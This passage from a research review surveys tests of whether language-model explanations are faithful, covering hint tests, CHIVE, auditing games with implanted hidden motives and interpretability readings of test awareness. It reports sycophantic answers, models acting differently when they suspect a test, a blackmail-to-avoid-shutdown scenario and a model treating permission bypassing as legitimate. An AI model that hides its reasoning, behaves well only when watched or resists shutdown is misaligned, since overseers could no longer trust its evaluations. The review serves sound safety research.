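A high value means that the same words drive the answer and the explanation, but the explanation could still be wrong about them. A low value suggests that the explanation came from a different part of the input. That is a warning sign, though an explanation may legitimately depend on words that the answer didn't need.

### Consistency or faithfulness?

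Parcalabescu and Frank argue that none of these tests, including their own, measures faithfulness. Faithfulness concerns the process inside the model, whereas the tests they review compare outputs, or how inputs affect outputs. They say the tests measure *self-consistency*, and that this is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A model could produce its answers by one internal process and matching explanations by another, and a deceptive model could learn to keep the two consistent.

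To support this, they ran the tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, which nobody had done before. The table shows the percentage of 100 examples that passed on one of the tasks, which was to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B, chat version | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words (reasons after the answer) | 65 | 52 | 58 |
| Hint | 1 | 38 | 100 |
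| Early answering | 53 | 27 | 0 |
| Filler tokens | 57 | 27 | 0 |
| Adding a mistake | 58 | 18 | 0 |
| Paraphrasing | 47 | 71 | 100 |

GPT-2 scores either 0% or 100% on each chain-of-thought test because it keeps its answer however the researchers change the text. This counts as a pass when the answer should stay the same and a fail when it should change. Chat training raises Llama's score on two tests and lowers it on four, so these results don't show whether chat training makes the model's explanations more faithful.

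Some of the tests may measure faithfulness despite the disagreement, since tests of different properties should give different results. The models were also close to guessing on this task. With three options, the two Llama models were right between 21% and 38% of the time, and there may be no good reasons to report for a guess. But because the results in the table disagree, none of these percentages can be used as *the* faithfulness of a model.

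The objection to passes is convincing, but fails are stronger evidence than the word "consistency" suggests. The researcher knows from the experiment that the hint changed the answer, so a model's statement that the hint played no part conflicts with that result as well as with the model's other outputs. *Position* (2026) accepts that these tests measure self-consistency and proposes using them as training objectives for language models.

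### Comparing the answer and the explanation inside the model

Yeo and colleagues keep the idea behind CC-SHAP but apply it to the model's activations. They replace a few input words so that the right answer changes, then patch in activations from the original run, one word position and one layer at a time. The effect of each patch on an output $y$ is

$$p_{\text{patched}}(y) - p_{\text{changed input}}(y)$$

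This produces a grid of effects for the answer and another for the explanation. The score, *Causal Faithfulness*, is the cosine similarity of the two grids. It is high if the answer and the explanation depend on the same activations.

They prefer patching to Shapley values because computing Shapley values requires feeding the model many unnatural fragments of text. In a check where two inputs differed by only a few words, patching ranked those words above the others in nearly 95% of cases, while SHAP, the standard way of estimating Shapley values, did so in at most half. However, the comparison favours patching, because patching measures recovery from a change to those same words.

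The chat-trained version of Gemma 2 scored higher than the base version at all three model sizes tested and on all three tasks. For example, the 9-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.24 to 0.40 on a task about spotting nonsensical statements. Under CC-SHAP, however, the chat version of the largest model scored lower than the base version on all three tasks, with a drop from 0.40 to 0.15 on commonsense questions. The base models received three worked examples in the prompt and the chat models received none, so chat training may not fully explain the differences.

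Causal Faithfulness doesn't depend directly on what the explanation means. "The second statement is absurd because fish can't drive" and "the second statement is sensible because fish can drive" might depend on much the same activations. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, therefore start from the content. A language model lists the concepts $c_1, \dots, c_p$ that the explanation cites, and an interpretability method tests each one inside the target model. The score is the share that pass:

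$$F = \frac{\text{cited concepts that the internal test supports}}{p}$$

One of their two applications uses questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as "What is the home country of the director of *Persona*?" If the model answers "Sweden" and explains that the director was Ingmar Bergman, they check whether Patchscopes, the verbalizer that reads single activations, finds Bergman at the relevant point in the model. Among correct answers, the share of explanations that passed this check rose from 48% for the smallest Gemma 2 model to 69% for the largest.

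This result depends heavily on the verbalizer. Li and colleagues found that Patchscopes can score well without drawing on the target model's knowledge. For example, it might produce Bergman's name from an activation that encodes only "the director of *Persona*". Even when the models answered correctly, Patchscopes found the correct link only 48% to 65% of the time. Bhan and colleagues suggest that the models sometimes reach the answer without the link, but Patchscopes can also miss a concept that is there, which could account for some of the gap. Finding Bergman in the activations also wouldn't show that the model used him to get to Sweden.

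The other application, which sorts news articles and legal clauses into categories, comes closer to testing whether the model uses a concept. Bhan and colleagues gradually subtract the concept's direction from the activations and measure how the answer's probability changes. Scores varied widely, with no clear relation to model size. For correct answers, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 96% on news and 56% on legal clauses.

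They also found a direction in the activations that partly distinguishes faithful from unfaithful explanations. Steering with it turned 9% to 11% of the unfaithful explanations into faithful ones, by their measure. Steering away from a direction for deceptiveness changed about 4%, so part of the effect may come simply from disturbing the explanation.

NeuroFaith checks whether the stated reasons are real, while the hint test checks whether the explanation mentions a known cause. An explanation that names one real but minor reason and omits the decisive one scores 100% on NeuroFaith. An explanation that mentions the hint passes the hint test even if the other reasons it gives are invented. The two tests can therefore disagree about the same explanation without either result being wrong.

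### How far the measures agree

Sun and colleagues compared six measures of faithfulness by training models on them. They sampled several chains of thought for each question, used one measure to pick the most and least faithful, trained the model towards the more faithful ones, and checked whether its scores on the other measures also rose. They used three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of questions. They left out the hint test because its results depend heavily on how the grader identifies acknowledgment.

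Training on a test that damages the reasoning improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases, and training on the unlearning score improved the damage tests' scores in 47 of 55. The four damage tests agreed less with each other. Training on one improved another in 45 of 72 cases on the first set of questions and 51 of 72 on the second, compared with about 36 expected if the tests were unrelated. The gains were also small. On the first set, training on the filler-token test raised the unlearning score by 0.040 on a scale from 0 to 1. That was 83% of the gain from training on the unlearning score directly, which was itself only about 0.05.

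*The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) compared three formulas for scoring the change after the same intervention and found that they agreed well, with correlations of at least 0.67. Scores agreed less between models. Correlations between two models' average scores across languages and tasks ranged from 0.10 to 0.52, so a finding about where one model's reasoning is faithful may not hold for another. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that the most faithful of three kinds of explanation also depended on the model. In sentiment classification, it was a counterfactual (a rewritten input that should change the answer) for Llama 2, a list of important words for Mistral, and the text with its important words blacked out for Falcon.

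Agreement between measures doesn't show which of them is right. To test that, researchers need explanations whose faithfulness they already know, as with the synthetic units used to check explanation scores. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) creates such cases by editing a model's stored facts. If the model answers that Rihanna is not a researcher because it has stored that she is a singer, an explanation that cites her singing is faithful and one that gives her another job is not. A good measure should rank the faithful explanation higher. On a test of this type, NeuroFaith did better than two older measures in six of nine settings. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* points out that such results depend on the tasks and test constructions used, and recommends reporting several measures together.

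### From planted hints to ordinary questions

A planted hint gives researchers one known cause and one predictable effect. Ordinary answers rarely have such a simple cause, and the difference shows in the results of *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026). Hase and Potts trained models to write reasoning from which a second language model could predict the first model's answer to a changed question. In one setting, the changed question left out a planted cue; in the other, it was a related question, perhaps with "most" changed to "least".

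In the cue setting, the second model acts as a monitor that decides whether the cue influenced the answer. Hase and Potts report

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{share of influenced answers caught} \times \text{share of uninfluenced answers cleared}}$$

A monitor that never flags influence scores zero. Training raised the score by about 35 points, and by 31 to 48 on four individual datasets. On one of them, the share of influenced answers the monitor caught rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's donut and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed and gave only moral reasons. After training, it was still sycophantic but disclosed this, writing that the act was inconsiderate but that it would adjust its response to align with her view.

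The second model's predictions improved by only about 2 points on related questions. On two of the four datasets, the gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from better reasoning. There was no gain on general-knowledge questions.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, cite the contrast between 35 and 2 as evidence that strong results with hints may overstate general performance. That seems right, although the 35 is measured in G-mean and the 2 in plain accuracy. Hase and Potts mention that about 80% of predictions in the cue setting are typically correct before training, so plain accuracy could have risen by at most about 20 points there. They also trained a separate model for each setting, so the contrast shows that the same method works much less well on ordinary questions, not that one model loses its honesty on them. Hase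 and Potts saw no transfer between the settings.

The improvement carried over to persuasive cues that the models had not trained on, but it was much smaller for cues that argue against an option, such as a fake code comment marking it as incorrect. When Hase and Potts trained a model on these discouraging cues, its G-mean rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for persuasive cues. The discouraging cues changed the model's answers almost as often as the persuasive ones did (18% of the time versus 22%), but training hardly improved the monitor's ability to detect when they had.

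## Testing whether explanations help predict behaviour or find hidden faults

Some tests measure an explanation's *uplift*, which is how much better someone performs a task with the explanation than without it. These tests don't assess whether the explanation is true, because researchers usually have no way to look that up. They can, however, check whether a prediction was right or whether an investigator found a fault the researchers had planted. Hase and Potts used a measure of this kind. When they trained models to write more faithful reasoning, a second model's predictions on ordinary related questions improved by only about 2 points.

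### Predicting the answer to an altered question

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two prediction tasks. In *forward simulation*, a reader uses an input and an explanation to predict the model's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the reader sees an input, the model's output and its explanation, then predicts the output for an altered input. In 2023, Yanda Chen and colleagues made the second task the basis of a standard called *counterfactual simulatability*, which judges an explanation by how well it helps a reader make these predictions. For example, if a model diagnoses heart disease and cites the patient's age, the reader should expect a different answer for a much younger patient with the same test results.

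Chen and colleagues measured only how often the reader was right with the explanation, which can make a useless explanation look good. If a model keeps its answer on 80% of the altered inputs, a reader who always predicts "no change" will be right 80% of the time. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore have each reader predict with and without the explanation and report the share of the possible improvement that it delivers:

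$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is 6 points out of a possible 20, or 30%.

The 18 models tested, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5, made yes-or-no judgements on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. For most subjects, the altered input was another real record that differed in at most two features. This avoids a problem in earlier tests, where the altered question could depend on something the explanation didn't cover. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a model's explanation is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and the reader has to predict its answer to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. That answer depends mainly on the weight the model assigns to a dollar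 bill, which the explanation doesn't mention.

Explanations from every model raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 points when averaged over five language models acting as readers, and NSG ranged from 11% to 36.5%. Mayne and colleagues also found that a model's own explanations helped more than those of another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. They take this as a sign that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

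In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve. Most misleading explanations did not involve a protected characteristic. In questions about income, changing a person's education made a misleading explanation about 1.4 times as likely, while changing sex, race or age made almost no difference. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts, and were not hiding a bias.

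How much explanations help depends on the reader and on how the questions are altered. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, altered general-knowledge questions such as "Do all birds fly?" in several ways, for instance by changing "all" to "some". Explanations raised the prediction accuracy of a weaker language-model judge by about 31 points and that of a stronger judge by only about 15, because the stronger judge already predicted well without them. Adding background facts to the question was a useful test for the weaker judge but left the stronger one little room to improve. Human readers also predicted better with explanations.

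Part of these large gains may come from the judges becoming more willing to guess. They could decline to predict, and before seeing any explanation, the weaker judge was right on only 40.5% of the questions with added facts, which is below chance for yes-or-no questions. If abstentions count as failures, guessing more often will raise the score even when the explanation gives the judge no useful information.

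### Unexpected behaviour in real conversations

Medical records and quiz questions are easy to alter, but they aren't the cases in which people most want an explanation. Karvonen and colleagues built a pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits, August 2026), that finds odd behaviour in ordinary use and tests what causes it. It has four steps:

- *Sampling*: the target model answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
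- *Screening*: Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for detecting the behaviour in a single answer, which stays the same from then on.
- *Editing*: an agent runs 10 to 15 experiments on possible causes. In each one it edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and measures how often the behaviour now occurs.
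- *Verification*: a judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and weak investigations drop out.

In one conversation, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of error in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent changed only the parameter names, to a and b, the error occurred in 1 of 30 answers.

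The error was just as common when the function appeared without the rest of the script, so the surrounding code did not cause it. With the names "upper" and "lower", Gemma made the error 57% of the time. Replacing only one of the two original names removed most of the errors, so the names caused the error mainly as a pair.

Karvonen and colleagues use the measured effects of the edits as their answer key. They don't use the agent's explanations, even convincing ones like this, because a language model wrote them and many are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit changes the frequency of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They label the claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discard everything in between.

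The gap between 15 and 50 points reduces mistakes due to chance. With 30 answers before and after the edit, the measured change can easily be off by 12 points. An edit that truly lowered a behaviour from 65% to 35% would still show a change of 15 points or less about one time in nine. Running each edit a second time removed around 10% of the claims and should catch some of these mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues also dropped claims with a vague cause or with edits that changed several things at once, and balanced true claims against false ones. This left 1,294 of Gemma's 4,433 claims. The false claims are plausible, since each is a hypothesis the agent thought worth testing.

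### Three tools that gave no uplift

The predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In other runs, it could also query the target model's activations up to five times using one of three tools: an *activation oracle* (a verbalizer that answers questions about an activation), an NLA, or an SAE with written descriptions of its features.

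The table shows how well each predictor separated true claims about Gemma from false ones, measured by AUROC.

| Evidence available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two made Gemini's predictions much worse. The result was the same for a second target model, for a model that reasons before answering, and for the full set of claims without the quality filters. Allowing more queries, or more tokens per query, made no difference. Claude Fable 5 spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool, but the tools still did not help.

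The tools didn't help because they usually described the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour itself, both of which the predictor could already see in the conversation. The predictor needed to know how the two were connected. Among 479 true claims, the NLA descriptions it requested stated the cause explicitly for only 3 (0.6%). Searching the descriptions at every token raised this to just 1.2%. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the predictions from the conversation improved the AUROC by only 0.001.

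The predictor also tended to treat a missing connection as evidence that there was none. With the NLA, its accuracy on false claims rose from 74% to 81%, but its accuracy on true claims fell from 73% to 63%.

Sometimes the descriptions pointed to the wrong cause. When one user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel, Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers. The predictor treated the default setting as irrelevant and lowered its estimate from 0.56 to 0.32.

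The target models' own explanations also gave no uplift on these claims for any of five readers. This conflicts with the positive result of Mayne and colleagues, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the task may explain the difference. A model that classifies a patient can cite features from a short list, whereas a model that misreads a function probably hasn't detected that the parameter names misled it, or it might not have made the mistake.

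Training on CHIVE's data worked better. Qwen3-8B and a much larger Qwen model learned to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour about as well as Opus could from the conversation, and the skill carried over to planted hints they had not trained on. But this is not evidence of self-knowledge, because when Karvonen and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Llama model on the same data about one of them, the other model predicted that model's behaviour as well as the model itself did.

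### How far the negative result reaches

Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons not to generalise too far. Anyone who can run the target model can test an edit directly, without an interpretability tool, so the test is a proxy for cases where direct checking isn't possible. The predictors could only read activations, because intervening on the model would have been close to running the experiment. Some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment. Tools that examine a network's weights or circuits might also find causal connections that these three miss.

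Their post about the work, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, adds that most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. More sophisticated behaviours, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer representations inside the model. In practice, investigators also focus on unusually specific tool outputs, which may be more informative than average ones.

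These are good reasons for caution, but the result is still relevant. The authors see failure on simple, checkable causes as a discouraging sign for harder ones, and would treat causal claims based on such tools as only suggestive. A co-author commenting under the post had thought the tools might help, for instance by revealing that a model had picked an option because it came first in a list. The result made that co-author less confident in the tools.

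### Auditing games

The same kinds of tools had done well in an *auditing game*, in which researchers train a fault into a model and measure whether an auditor can find it. Anthropic used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips, that all came from one hidden motive. The auditor wins by identifying that motive.

An auditor with NLAs won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data that had implanted the motive. Without NLAs, it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Interpretability tools had previously helped auditors win this game by leading them to the training data. That may not work in a real audit, where the relevant data might be extremely rare or not exist as a distinct set.

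This is at least a fourfold improvement, but the auditor still failed in more than five out of six runs. The win rate also doesn't show how often the auditor confidently named the wrong motive. Researchers can identify such errors in the game because they know the correct answer, which they wouldn't in a real audit.

The results may differ partly because implanted faults are easier to see. Karvonen and colleagues point out that training a model narrowly on one quirk tends to leave traces unrelated to the current prompt. If a model has learned to keep a secret word, an investigator can look at which concepts are active just before it replies and pick out one that appears nowhere in the conversation. That approach fails for randomNum because the cause is in the prompt, among everything else the model is reading.

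In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare each neuron in a model that has received extra training with the same neuron in the original, and report that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviours. The comparison requires a copy of the model from before the fault appeared, which an auditor won't have if the fault arose gradually during ordinary training.

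AuditBench (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) tests auditing techniques on a set of models with implanted hidden behaviours, and Karvonen and colleagues list it among the studies in which such tools clearly helped. Testing on several models gives better evidence than testing on one, but the models may all share artefacts of their training. Karvonen and colleagues report that the results in *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski and colleagues, 2026) vary significantly with how researchers trained the fault into each model organism (a model given a fault for study). A tool that outperforms others on one set of models might therefore do worse than them if researchers implanted the same faults by another method.

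The two kinds of test also require different skills. An auditor needs one good lead and can ignore dozens of useless descriptions, whereas CHIVE supplies the hypothesis and tests whether it can be correctly judged true or false. This is why many researchers defend NLAs as a source of hypotheses. To test that defence, Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which an NLA had revealed the cause of a behaviour, and asked older Claude models to guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. In one case, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian because some training prompts had been translated but their replies had not. In all four cases, the older model named the right cause in its first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts.

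This weakens the case that the NLA was needed to think of these causes. However, the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers and might have hinted at them in the wording. Someone also still has to determine which of the three guesses is right, and CHIVE found that the tools did not improve that skill.

### What the model believed

The most consequential readings are about beliefs. Before a release, Anthropic puts Claude in simulated situations where it could do harm, and the results are hard to interpret if Claude behaves well because it suspects a test. In one scenario, Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude declined without saying that it suspected a test, but the NLA's output included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

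In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, NLA descriptions showed signs 16% of the time that Claude was aware it was being tested, though Claude never said so. They showed the same signs on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations.

The last figure is a useful control because it shows that NLAs don't find suspicion everywhere. But it compares benchmark problems with conversations of every kind, so the gap could partly reflect the subject or style of the text. Real programming requests that resemble the benchmark would be a better comparison. Even if the NLA explanations are correct, they don't show whether the suspicion affected what Claude did.

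Changing the prompt can't easily settle this. Researchers could make the scenario more realistic and see whether the model behaves worse, but the CHIVE co-author notes that it is very hard to build a convincing scenario that offers an opportunity for serious harm. The added realism may also change other things that affect the model's decision.

Claims about what a model believes often imply a prediction about its behaviour. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* quotes a statement from an Anthropic safety report that a model viewed bypassing its permissions as a legitimate strategy. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them if it had thought doing so was illegitimate. CHIVE tests such predictions, and the tools didn't help with them.

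Intervening on the model can provide independent evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted from its activations a direction associated with awareness of being tested, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) presents this as an example of how to do useful interpretability work. The result is evidence that the awareness affected behaviour, which reading activations alone could not show. The evidence is stronger if subtracting random directions of the same size doesn't have the same effect, since a strong enough disturbance might itself impair the model's good behaviour.

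How much a second method adds depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose that a model suspects a test in 20% of the cases examined, and that each of two methods detects 60% of the real suspicions and raises a false alarm in 10% of the other cases. If one method reports suspicion, the probability that it is right is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = 60\%$$

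If both methods report it, the probability rises to 90% when their errors are independent, but stays at 60% when both always respond to the same misleading phrase in the scenario. Agreement between an NLA and an SAE that read the same activation is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between an NLA and an experiment that changes the prompt.

In their audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the NLA findings with other interpretability techniques and with variations of the prompt. But even where several methods agree, the tool may have added little. Most case studies in Anthropic's safety reports don't show what an investigator would have concluded from the transcript alone, so readers can't tell how much of the evidence came from looking inside the model.

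### When a correct explanation doesn't help

Most of these experiments use language models as readers, but *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 200 people. Each saw a series of jagged curves that a simulated AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. Curves in one class had a peak at a key location, and curves in the other had a valley there. The location varied from curve to curve, and the curves contained many similar peaks and valleys elsewhere. A coloured band marked the part of the curve the AI had supposedly used. Depending on the group, the band covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the correct region.

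After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's decision on 20 new curves.

| Correctness of the explanation | Average accuracy (chance is 50%) | Participants who described the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

More correct explanations helped people predict the AI's decisions, but even perfectly correct ones didn't help everyone. With perfectly correct explanations, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions, while many of the others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule, and 9 described a wrong one. People also judged their own understanding poorly. In the group with 70% correct explanations, 40% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, though nobody predicted more than 15 decisions correctly.

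The explanations in this study were coloured bands that marked a region without saying what to look for in it. A sentence such as "the AI checks for a peak or a valley in the marked region" would have revealed the rule, so the figures may not apply to explanations written by language models. The study also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the least correct bands were useless or harmful. But it does separate whether an explanation is correct from whether it helps the reader predict the next decision. Faithfulness scores tend to merge these questions, even though an explanation can identify exactly what drove one decision and still leave the reader unable to predict the next.

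### Judging a method by its results

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Nanda and colleagues argue that researchers easily fool themselves and should measure progress with *proxy tasks*, which give objective feedback and stand in for a goal that matters. They consider a proxy good if success on it would make them think they were closer to that goal.

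Their main evidence is their own work on SAEs. The team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations for a given number of active features, but in hindsight couldn't say what a better score meant. They learned more from proxy tasks. For example, they had expected a classifier built on a few interpretable features to generalise better to unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false, and they could not have known it from the reconstruction scores.

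Anthropic's team made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that the team had mainly aimed to understand fully how networks work, but now concentrates on research likely to affect safety within 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may catch fewer faults. Investigations of real misconduct by AI systems also often depend on what a model was "thinking". Researchers can't check answers about a model's thinking directly, so the team will first need to show that its tools are reliable on questions whose answers can be checked.

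A forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects to the change because interpretability methods require extra resources and then have to compete with simpler methods that don't look inside the model. The post argues that the work that survives will be whatever beat those methods, even if it produced no understanding. A commenter on the DeepMind team's post argues that people rarely foresee the uses of important discoveries, so choosing projects by their expected benefit could rule out the best ones.

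The objection is strongest when applied to successful results. Nine of the people in Baer and colleagues' study predicted well while holding a false theory of the rule, so a high prediction score doesn't show that the theory is true. A failed test can also mislead, since a true explanation doesn't help a reader who could already predict the answer. Still, it counts against a method if it doesn't help with the task its users want it for. NLA descriptions almost never contain the reason a model acted, which matters if investigators rely on them to find that reason.

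A false explanation can still predict a model's behaviour if the feature it names is correlated with the one the model uses. Suppose a model relies on a patient's cholesterol, but its stated reason is age. If older patients usually have higher cholesterol, the false explanation will predict the model's answers for most real patients. Changing only the age would reveal the error, because the model's answer would stay the same. CHIVE helps catch such errors by requiring each edit to change only one thing.
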